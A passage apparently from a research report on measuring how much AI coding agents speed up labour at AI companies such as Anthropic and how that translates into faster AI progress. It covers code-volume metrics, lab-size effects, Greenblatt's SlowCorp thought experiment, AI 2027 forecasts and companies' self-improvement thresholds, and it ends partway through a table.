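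Anthropic could test this directly by taking samples of old human code and new AI code, removing every line that isn't needed for the code to work, and comparing how much is left.

Some of the new code is for Cadillac tasks and is barely useful. At METR, for example, Kwa has seen colleagues use AI to make a visual map of a project's tasks, build a web page for watching long agent runs, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The CES formula already accounts for some of this, because extra code is worth less when the elasticity is low. Kwa would discount the speedup further only if staff produce more of this low-value code than the model predicts.

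If people use their time sensibly, even this code is worth at least the time they spend on it. When AI makes a piece of code 25 times faster to write, that is a twenty-fifth of the time it would have taken by hand. The code may be worth much more. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

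However, people might not use their time sensibly. Programming with agents can be more fun than planning experiments, so researchers may do more of it. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down. Kwa attributes part of that to inexperience, which doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code. Kwa expects wasted time to distort the figures more as AI gets faster, whereas verbosity should distort them by closer to a constant factor.

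The average also depends on who counts as a contributor. Anthropic counts everyone who has written merged code in the past twelve months. Suppose 100 engineers merge 100 lines a day each and 50 occasional contributors merge 10 each, for an average of 70. If the occasional contributors stop, the average rises to 100, although nobody has become more productive. Kwa considers a large effect of this kind unlikely. If salespeople have started to write code, the average may understate the gain among engineers.

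The count also includes people who don't do research. An engineer who adds features to a customer product may write eight times as much code without helping to train the next model. Kwa notes that if the gains are concentrated in such jobs, research has sped up by less than his calculation implies.

### Kwa's estimate and his colleagues' doubts

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers a serial labour speedup of about 2.5. He thinks the figure could be below 2 only if verbosity, barely useful code or wasted time had very large effects and AI helped little with anything except code. If AI made other work just 1.3 times faster, the basic Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

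Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a twofold speedup for a single researcher plausible, but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose, and that about half of what remains after adjusting for this might have very little value. If so, the increase in useful code would be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. He is also more worried than Kwa about which contributors the average covers.

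Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, 2.5 times as much useful code gives a speedup of only 1.58, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55. Neither of Rush's corrections is extreme, and the figure for verbosity is lower than Kwa's central estimate. A speedup above 2 is therefore plausible, but the code count alone doesn't establish it. The elasticity affects the estimate much less than the quality of the code and the share of time researchers used to spend writing it.

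### When code outruns the rest of the work

Merging code is only one step towards a better model or product. Anthropic reports that as more code moved through the company, human review became a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before staff can merge it. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot website, so it may ease the bottleneck somewhat. Staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

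If AI lets a team pursue more of its ideas, the additional ones will usually be less promising. Suppose a team has ideas for ten tools, worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Without AI, it has time to build only the best three, worth 27 in total. With AI, it builds all ten, worth 55. The team builds more than three times as many tools but produces only about twice the value. It could gain even less if customers or colleagues have no time to use the additional tools.

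### Shares of AI-written code

Companies publish the share of their code that AI writes more often than they publish a speedup. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. Chan and colleagues cite 50% for new code at Google.

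These shares are hard to interpret even alongside the amount of code. If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times as much as engineers used to merge in total. Anthropic explains that this remainder includes code from Claude that it can't trace and files that other programs generate automatically, so the increase doesn't show that engineers now type more code by hand.

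The share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If it rises from 98% to 99%, the share of code written by people halves, but the published figure barely changes. Neither figure includes the time people spend deciding what to build and checking the result.

Some of Anthropic's other speedup figures don't measure how much faster research goes. In one test, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model so that the code runs faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold figure measures only the speed of the code, and Anthropic warns that it depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

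Anthropic also publishes how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by a Claude model. This is good evidence that agents have become more useful, but people mostly give agents tasks they expect the agents to complete, and the rate doesn't cover work that staff never tried to hand over.

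### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index intended to cover more than code. It rates research and development tasks on a scale designed by Epoch AI. Raj explains the levels in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI isn't involved. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement.

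By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but did not reach level 5 in any of it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index is a prototype that Anthropic based on internal records, including Slack messages.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest sign so far that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures show a rapid change in who does the work. But the levels describe how much direction AI needs, and a task that AI leads may save a lot of staff time or very little.

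Suppose the percentages refer to the time the work would take staff without AI, and Claude leads 26% of it, collaborates on 64% and has a smaller role in the remaining 10%. Suppose it saves staff nine tenths of their time on the work it leads and none on the last 10%. With the same index, staff would work 2.2 times faster overall if collaboration saved them half of their time, but only 1.4 times faster if it saved them a tenth.

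The result also depends on which tasks the list includes. Epoch AI has published a first attempt at a full list for AI research, with over sixty tasks in six categories. If a list divides programming into twenty tasks but treats choosing a research direction as one, a simple average will mostly reflect programming. A company can correct for this if it knows how much time staff spend on each task and weights the tasks accordingly.

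Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any moment in August. This figure measures activity, and the agents may not all have been doing useful work. In its transcript study, METR noted that staff member A sometimes put an agent in a loop that repeated the same instructions, and that the agent could keep running after it had stopped making real progress.

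### Records that would narrow the estimates

Several of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose use records that companies already have or could easily collect, but each could also change for reasons unrelated to labour speedup:

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | The company employs fewer of them | Budget cuts |
| Distribution of compute | More goes to running AI inside the company | Agents do more work of little value |
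| Capital share of research spending | Compute takes up more of the budget | Chips cost more, or training runs grow |
| AI permission lists | AI may take more actions without approval | The company relaxes its rules |

Chan and colleagues suggest using software to automatically record how researchers divide their time. This may be the most useful of their proposals for estimating the speedup, though it would raise privacy concerns and take more effort than counting staff or chips.

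With those records, Anthropic could test Kwa's model. If its researchers still spend half their time coding, as he assumes they did before AI, the elasticity is about 1 and coding is eight times faster. If they now spend 17%, the elasticity is about 0.5 and coding is 23 times faster. The overall speedup would be similar, but a 23-fold coding speedup is much easier to check against what people see at work. Anthropic would still have to estimate how much time its researchers spent coding before AI, perhaps from old calendars and project records.

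Time records can't show how valuable the work is, so evaluators would still need surveys for that. METR also proposes calculating time-savings factors during a randomised trial to see how well they predict the measured uplift.

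## Whether the multiplier is the same in small and large laboratories

Much of the published evidence on labour speedups at AI companies comes from Anthropic. Anyone who applies a figure from Anthropic to a laboratory a tenth of its size has to assume that AI helps both about equally. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt compares AI with faster staff at "an AI company" but doesn't say how large the company is. The same AI system can give a small and a large company the same speedup or very different ones, depending mainly on whether the amount of AI labour grows with the number of staff.

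### Help for each worker or a fixed pool

Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as fast at everything. The serial labour speedup is then 2 at any size, whether the laboratory has 100 staff or 1,000.

The multiplier can also be constant if AI adds workers instead of speed. If every employee directs nine AI workers, each as good as she is, a laboratory of 100 has the labour of 1,000 people and a laboratory of 1,000 has the labour of 10,000. Both have a parallel labour speedup of 10.

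The result changes if a laboratory gets 900 AI workers however many people it employs. With N staff and A AI workers of equal ability:

Parallel labour speedup = (N + A)/N = 1 + A/N

| Human staff | Speedup with nine AI workers per employee | Speedup with 900 AI workers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.09 |

In the last column, the AI adds 900 people's worth of labour to every laboratory. The multiplier falls as staff size grows only because a larger staff does more work without the AI.

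Greenblatt's definition mostly avoids this problem because it sets the inference budget equal to total salaries. If an AI worker costs a ninth of an average salary, the budget buys nine AI workers per employee, whatever the size of the laboratory. In practice, a company may run out of chips long before it has spent that much. Forethought's calculator, which estimates how much full automation would speed up AI progress, assumes that the number of automated researchers is proportional to compute. On that assumption, two laboratories with the same number of chips per employee get the same multiplier, while one with few staff and many chips gets a much larger one.

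A count of AI workers is therefore of little use without a count of staff. Even if all of Anthropic's 30,000 agents were doing useful work, they would be a huge addition to a company of 300 people but a modest one to a company of 30,000.

### Crowding

A constant parallel speedup doesn't guarantee a constant serial speedup, because extra workers get in one another's way. A tenfold rise in headcount is equivalent to about a fivefold serial speedup at a parallelisation exponent of 0.7, but only a twofold speedup at 0.3.

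If the exponent is the same at every size, nine AI workers per employee still give every laboratory the same serial speedup. But the exponent may well fall as a laboratory grows. The next table uses illustrative exponents of 0.7 for the smallest laboratory, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.3 for the largest.

| Human staff | Serial speedup with nine AI workers per employee | Serial speedup with 900 AI workers in total |
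|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 1.03 |

Small laboratories now gain more even when the AI budget grows with payroll. The difference would be larger if, as Trammell proposes, only a limited number of researchers could usefully work at once. If the limit were 5,000 workers, for example, a laboratory with 100 human staff could use all of its 900 AI workers, but a laboratory with 5,000 human staff could use none of its 45,000.

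That large laboratory could still gain from AI that made its existing staff faster. It could also gain from AI that made work easier to divide and recombine, which would raise the ceiling. A higher ceiling would not help a laboratory far below the current one, so an AI that was unusually good at coordination might help large laboratories more than small ones.

### Other differences between laboratories

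Some of the work of adopting AI doesn't depend much on headcount. Suppose AI doubles everyone's speed but ten people have to maintain the tools that connect it to the company's code and chips. A laboratory of 100 then has 90 people working at double speed, for a speedup of 1.8. A laboratory of 1,000 has 990, for a speedup of 1.98. Greenblatt's six months of integration would cover setting up the tools but not maintaining them.

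Companies also have to find out what AI is good for. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Those that received information about how other firms had reorganised production around AI found 44% more uses for it than the rest. So even young technology firms miss many uses of AI on their own. A large laboratory can employ someone full-time to look for them, though a small one may reorganise more easily once it knows what to do.

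Reviewing and coordinating work probably takes a larger share of staff time in large laboratories. If it takes 10% of their time in a small laboratory and 40% in a large one, and AI makes everything else ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives speedups of 5.3 and 2.2. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports on a company whose management told developers to double their output with AI. Output per developer approached double after ten months, but the number of changes waiting for review outgrew the staff's capacity. The study covers only one company, so it doesn't show whether a smaller one would have had the same trouble.

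Laboratories with different amounts of compute per researcher may also do different kinds of research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, suggests that AI labour could partly get around a shortage of compute by running smaller experiments or doing work that needs no large ones, such as building the software around a model. A small laboratory that mainly builds such software could therefore gain a lot from AI despite having little compute. A compute shortage should affect the serial speedup less than it affects output, because Greenblatt's fast human staff would face the same shortage.

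Staff quality tends to fall as a laboratory grows, which could raise or lower the multiplier. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 software developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% and less experienced developers gained more. This suggests that a large laboratory with many junior engineers might gain more than a small group of experts. But those experiments tested an assistant that suggests code, and experts may be much better than juniors at directing agents and noticing their mistakes.

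### Evidence by size of firm

In METR's survey of technical workers, people at startups seemed to report larger gains in value from AI than others. METR says there is only some evidence for this, and the survey can't separate the effect of a firm's size from that of other features of startups. People there may use newer tools, have fewer rules about using them, or be more enthusiastic. METR is much smaller than a frontier laboratory, yet its staff reported the smallest gains.

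A larger survey found almost no difference between large firms, defined as those with at least 500 employees, and smaller ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 US finance executives how much AI had changed output per worker at their firms.

| | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in output per worker from AI, 2025 | 2.10% | 1.67% |
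| Expected gain, 2026 | 3.06% | 2.97% |

The small firms spent somewhat more on AI per employee, so these gains are not for equal budgets. Large firms planned to put 31% of their 2026 AI spending into developing or customising their own systems, compared with 24% at small firms, which fits the idea that such work is more worthwhile when more people use the result. But these are mostly ordinary companies, and a gain of 3% is too small to show how a gain of 300% would vary with size. The executives' estimates also looked high. They reported an average gain of 1.8% for 2025, but their reported effects on revenue and employment implied only 0.6%.

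Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups that build their business around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native startups had 25% fewer staff but similar valuations. They had a larger share of engineers, and smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers. According to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the 25% comes from startups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and the gap was 12% in a broader sample.

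If valuations measured output, producing the same output with 25% fewer people would be a parallel speedup of 1.33, and the 12% gap would give 1.14. But valuations measure what investors expect, and investors have been keen on AI. The comparison is also between firms that build on AI and firms that don't, so it can't show whether a given AI helps a firm of 13 more than a firm of 1,300.

Factors other than size clearly matter. *Engineering Signals* also cites a finding that access to GitHub's Copilot raised the number of pull requests per week by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but by only 7.5% to 8.7% at the consulting firm Accenture, which is also enormous. If the same tool can help one large company about twice as much as another, we could learn almost nothing about the effect of size by comparing one small laboratory with one large one.

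None of this research compares AI laboratories of different sizes that use the same models with the same budget per employee. A company could approximate this comparison using its own small and large teams, although those teams would share the same tools, chips and management.

### Three companies with the same total compute

Without direct evidence, people have tried to reason about how AI research responds to very different amounts of labour. The most developed attempt is *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which Greenblatt wrote in 2025 with help from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. It describes three imaginary companies and measures their compute in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI.

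| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of today's frontier companies | Mixed, as if a frontier company had expanded quickly | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

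NormalCorp resembles a frontier company of the near future. It has around 300 experienced people, and most of its other employees are more like typical technology workers. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people. The factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock. A calendar year would feel like 50 years to the AI researchers, and the company's chips would seem 50 times slower, so the table gives AutomatedCorp more time and fewer chips.

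Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match the algorithmic progress SlowCorp makes in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp involves the same 50-fold increase in time as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, a larger increase in staff and another improvement in quality. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

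The two increases in staff differ because he tries to allow for crowding. NormalCorp has 5 times as many staff as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. This is roughly equivalent to applying an exponent of 0.7 to the staff increase in the first step and 0.3 in the second, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. Including the 50-fold difference in time, but not the difference in quality, each step multiplies effective labour by about 160.

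One reader accepted the general argument but thought a multiplier of 10 was more likely than 20, because large projects are hard to divide and manage. Greenblatt replied that crowding matters less here than it seems. Even with an exponent of 0.4, the additional workers are equivalent to about a fivefold increase in speed, which is small compared with the 50-fold increase the AIs already have.

### The slow aliens

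Someone could agree that SlowCorp would make little progress and still doubt that AutomatedCorp would be much faster, because today's researchers may already think fast enough to make good use of their chips. Greenblatt responds by imagining aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose AI researchers are no better than our median ones.

An ordinary alien company would resemble SlowCorp, and the aliens would regard something like NormalCorp as a fantastic automated company. If NormalCorp is at least ten times as productive as SlowCorp, a sceptical alien would be wrong to argue that faster researchers would hardly help because chips already limit progress. We could be making the same mistake about AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt thinks we should guess about the same gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp as from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, unless we have some way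 to tell that returns start to diminish at human speed.

He argues that historical comparisons don't provide that information, because the aliens could make them too. A detailed understanding of how AI research works might provide it, but he doubts that anyone could be confident in such an understanding without experiments that vary the amount of labour.

The argument can't hold at every speed. The researchers at AutomatedCorp could use it to predict another large gain from AIs 50 times faster than themselves, and those AIs could use it again. Greenblatt accepts that there are limits, for instance when more thought would not improve researchers' choice of experiments, but he sees no particular reason to believe that we are close to them. The alien argument is therefore a good reply to someone who assumes that human speed is special, but it is weak evidence for any particular number.

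### Reasons the steps might differ

Greenblatt lists several reasons why slowing a company down might hurt more than speeding it up would help. A week is awkwardly short for people, who need time to start a project and to switch between tasks. He suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead, with the same total compute. He also points out that, for similar reasons, 50 years could be more than 50 times as useful as one year, but he still expects the week to be the harsher constraint.

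The changes in quality differ too. SlowCorp loses its best people while its median stays the same, whereas AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of today's best but has nobody better. If a few excellent researchers matter most, losing them would hurt more than gaining thousands of them would help. Greenblatt could have made the steps match by giving AutomatedCorp some researchers far better than any human, but he thought this would be harder to imagine.

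A more serious objection is that companies already try to balance their spending on staff and chips. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat with land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps. The CES production function shows how much this could matter. Suppose labour and compute start in balance with equal weights, compute stays fixed, and labour changes by a factor of 160:

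| Elasticity of substitution | Slowdown with 160 times less labour | Speedup with 160 times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 13 times | 13 times |
| 2 | 3.4 times | 47 times |

The steps are equal only in the middle row. In the top row, SlowCorp is almost useless and AutomatedCorp is barely better than NormalCorp. So a strong intuition that SlowCorp would fail does not by itself support a high estimate for AutomatedCorp, and could even be a sign that labour and compute are strong complements.

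Greenblatt is sceptical that the balance between labour and compute matters much. Research compute grew by a factor of more than ten million in the 12 years or so after AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition model. He takes this as evidence against the idea that one input stops helping when the balance leaves a narrow range. Companies also can't simply pay for much faster staff, so there is no reason to think they have reached the ideal amount of labour. A commenter replied that the scarce input might be experiments near the size of the largest models, and that the number of these experiments had not grown in the same way.

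In Redwood Research's 2026 post on Mythos, Greenblatt favours something close to the Cobb-Douglas rule, with a labour exponent of 0.55. Under that rule, a 160-fold increase in labour would make algorithmic progress about 16 times faster, which falls between his lower figure and his best guess. But he trusts the rule only for increases of less than about 30-fold, and says the relationship might be quite different for larger ones.

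Another commenter argued that much of SlowCorp's trouble would come from using methods designed for a different kind of company. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, and today's large training runs take longer than the one week it has. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have built training runs that finish in a day and automated much more of its testing. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than a company suddenly put in this position.

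This objection weakens the inference from SlowCorp, because AutomatedCorp would have decades of thinking time to adapt its methods. It should therefore be compared with a SlowCorp that has also adapted, which is close to what Greenblatt's aliens would have. The commenter couldn't picture such a company well enough to say how slow it would be, so the comparison doesn't give an estimate for AutomatedCorp.

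Other readers had trouble with the thought experiment. One kept thinking about how badly a training run divides among 50 times as many chips, even though Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this. He suggested imagining chips that are 50 times faster instead. Another reader preferred to think of automation as more people who can think for longer between experiments. That reader suspected that the returns to longer thinking diminish steeply, and that people learn good research judgement mostly by running experiments. AutomatedCorp can't run more experiments with the same compute.

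### What follows for laboratories of different sizes

The comparison of the three companies tests how progress responds to labour when total compute is fixed. If Greenblatt is right that the steps are roughly equal, a given serial labour speedup should produce a similar gain in algorithmic progress whether a laboratory starts with slow staff or fast ones. The same AI could still give different laboratories different serial speedups.

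His allowance for crowding implies the opposite for AI that adds workers. Suppose AI gives a laboratory four additional workers per employee, each as good and as fast as a person. With his exponents, a laboratory of 800 gets a serial speedup of 3.1 and a laboratory of 4,000 gets only 1.6. He chose these exponents to make his argument cautious rather than from measurements, but they show how easily one laboratory's multiplier could be wrong for another. AI that makes each person faster avoids this particular problem, but current systems partly speed people up and partly add workers.

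Once AI does all the research, the number of human staff matters much less. Greenblatt assumes that each of AutomatedCorp's 200,000 AI researchers runs on about ten H100s, so they use a fifth of the company's 10 million chips. A company with the same chips and only 400 human staff could run just as many AI researchers. Its labour would have grown by a far larger multiple than NormalCorp's, but the two companies would now do research at about the same pace. The number of chips would then be a better measure of a laboratory's size than the number of staff.

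## From faster labour to faster AI progress

An AI company whose staff work ten times faster won't improve its models ten times as fast. The staff still share the same chips, so they get only a tenth as much computing for the same amount of work. Faster researchers also can't speed up the part of AI progress that comes from building bigger data centres and training larger models.

Forecasters therefore have to convert a labour speedup into a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI progress speeds up. Some multipliers cover only algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to turn compute into capable models. Others cover overall progress, which also includes growth in training compute.

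### Greenblatt's conversion

Greenblatt gives his current conversion in Redwood Research's post on Mythos. He first imagines a company whose staff work X times faster and have X times as much compute for experiments. Its research would go X times faster. This ignores the fact that improvements get harder to find, so it describes the pace at one moment rather than over several years. He then guesses how much each input contributes:

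Algorithmic progress = (serial labour speedup)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With no extra compute, a fourfold labour speedup makes algorithmic progress 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If models improve by six points in a year, four come from algorithms and two from larger training runs. With fourfold labour, algorithms contribute 8.6 points and larger training runs still contribute two, for a total of 10.6. Overall progress is then 1.76 times as fast, which he rounds to 1.75.

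For a tenfold labour speedup, the same calculation gives:

Overall progress = 2/3 × 10^0.55 + 1/3 = 2.7

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour as well. They give very different results:

| Serial labour speedup | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Overall progress, exponent 0.55 | Overall progress, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
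| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

An earlier formula of his gave about 3.2 for a tenfold speedup, but he now calls that modelling out of date.

The two-thirds share is another guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, attribute about half of progress to training compute. With that share and an exponent of 0.55, a tenfold labour speedup makes overall progress 2.3 times as fast.

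### How far compute limits the gain

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas rule, which he trusts only for increases of less than about 30-fold. People who expect compute to be a severe bottleneck choose a lower elasticity of substitution. The next table uses the CES formula with his weights for labour and algorithms, and changes only the elasticity.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Overall progress, 4x labour | Overall progress, 10x labour | Overall progress, unlimited labour |
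|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 17 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.8 | 2.7 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.5 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no labour speedup could double overall progress. At 0.8, compute is still a bottleneck, but it has little effect until labour has grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are 2.58, which would put AI research beyond the table's bottom row, and roughly zero, which would put it in the top row, so they hardly narrow the range.

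Kokotajlo and Lifland instead polled six AI safety researchers informally. The median answers were that ten times as much compute would make their research 1.18 times as fast, and a tenth as much would slow it to 0.6 times its current pace. The slowdown, a factor of 1.67, is much larger than the speedup, as one would expect if labour and compute were complements. But the sample was small, and the respondents' work probably uses less compute than research at a frontier laboratory.

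To allow for that difference, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow frontier researchers to 40% of their current pace, and a 30-fold cut to about 22%. Staff who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own work, so their research would go about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). Greenblatt's central exponent gives 6.5. This agreement is limited evidence for either figure, because both are guesses and Greenblatt describes his model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's.

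### A hundredfold coding speedup in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland made these estimates for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its first milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding for AI research as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times faster. The company can run 30 copies of it for every human researcher. They estimate that it would make coding about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only five times faster.

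By Amdahl's law, even a fivefold speedup looks too high. If coding takes half of a research project's time and the rest stays the same, coding 100 times faster makes the project only 1.98 times faster. A fivefold speedup would require coding to take about 81% of the original time. The rest of the project includes waiting for experiments and discussing what to try next, which a superhuman coder would hardly speed up.

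Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that these activities become bottlenecks. Their reply is that staff with almost unlimited coding labour would organise research differently:

| Change | Effect on algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
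| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Relying on copies with the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first change is the least obvious. Suppose a company gives its best team 20% of its chips. Today, giving that team all of them might make it only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could start its next experiment as soon as the last one finished, and might go five times faster. The company could then give each urgent project all of its chips for a short time.

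Multiplying the estimates gives a central figure of 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to five. This answers the objection in principle, because Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same way. But each factor is a guess, and the method seems to produce high numbers. When they applied it to a superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses the experiments, it gave a factor of 417, which they thought was too high, so they used 25 instead.

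Forethought's interviews had the same problem. Five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of overall progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about five. When they estimated the separate causes of the speedup, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, the product of the factors averaged about 14. People may count the same benefit under several headings, so the lower direct estimates are probably more reliable. The interviews also date from early 2024, and staff can now partly observe effects that the interviewees had to imagine.

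### Progress multipliers in the forecasts

AI 2027's "AI R&D progress multiplier" covers only software (algorithms and data). It compares a leading company that uses AI in its research with one that can use only AI from 2024 or earlier. Neither company can increase its compute significantly. If the second company needs five weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The scenario assigns 5 to the superhuman coder, 25 to the superhuman researcher, 250 to an AI far better than any human researcher, and 2,000 to superintelligence.

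The forecast uses these multipliers to shorten estimates of how long people would take without AI. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people would typically need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. At a constant multiplier of 5, this would take almost ten months, and at 25, about two months. In their simulation, the multiplier rises during this period, and the median time is about 0.3 years, or roughly four months.

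The companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive treated a permanent doubling of research productivity as a permanent doubling of the growth rate of software efficiency. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that this was a mistake, because each further improvement takes more research than the last. A one-off doubling of productivity therefore speeds up growth at first, but the effect gradually fades. Growth stays at twice the old rate only if productivity keeps rising.

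The new model corrects this, and its multiplier is called "AI software R&D uplift". The model also includes experiment compute as an input, which the old timelines calculation left out. With Lifland's settings, a smaller effect from early automation, partly due to the correction, pushed the forecast about two years later. Including experiment compute pushed it about one more year.

In August 2026 the group started to forecast the full automation of coding from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. An engineer without AI has an uplift of 1, so subtracting one leaves only the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and full automation at an uplift of 20:

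| Months from August 2026 | Uplift minus one | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 21 | 19 | 20 |

These guesses put full automation in about May 2028. If the starting uplift was really 1.5, the date would move by only one doubling time, or five months. The doubling time itself matters more, because at three and a half months full automation would come about six months earlier. Anthropic's staff polls suggested a rate at least that fast, but Kokotajlo chose a slower one, partly out of deference to other forecasters. The extrapolation covers only coding, so the full model still has to convert coding uplift into AI progress, which is also limited by experiment compute.

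### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of overall progress. The Mythos Preview system card, which Kwa quotes, requires the doubling to be sustained and attributable to AI, so extra progress from a larger chip budget doesn't count.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used labour to define its "High" level of AI self-improvement and progress to help define the next level, "Critical". A model counted as "High" if it helped as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" required fully automated AI research. One sign of this was producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one level for AI that had made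 progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for AI that could do the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost.

These levels are far apart. If each assistant is worth one more average colleague, OpenAI's High level is a parallel labour speedup of 2. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, that equals a serial speedup of 1.41, which makes overall progress only 14% faster under Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic's threshold requires 100% faster progress. OpenAI's fivefold pace would require a serial speedup of about 34, slightly more than the formula is meant for. In the blog post *2027*, therandomarchivist mentions that OpenAI classed its Astra 6.2 model as High in November 2026. If the 2025 definition still applied, that classification is compatible with anything from almost no change in the pace of progress to a very large one.

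Counting only AI's contribution also leaves out growth in compute, which matters for safety because a company could stay below Anthropic's threshold while its models improved very quickly. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year at a compute exponent of 0.45. If compute grew eightfold over two years while AI doubled the effect of labour, research input would be 5.1 times as large, but Anthropic's threshold would only just have been reached. The 5.1 figure overstates the change in pace, because progress at today's rate already depends on growing inputs.

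### How much labour speedup a doubling needs

The Mythos card stated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic had observed. The observed figure was the fourfold gain from its staff survey, so this suggests an uplift of about 40. Other estimates are much lower:

| Estimate | Serial labour speedup needed | What doubles |
|---|---|---|
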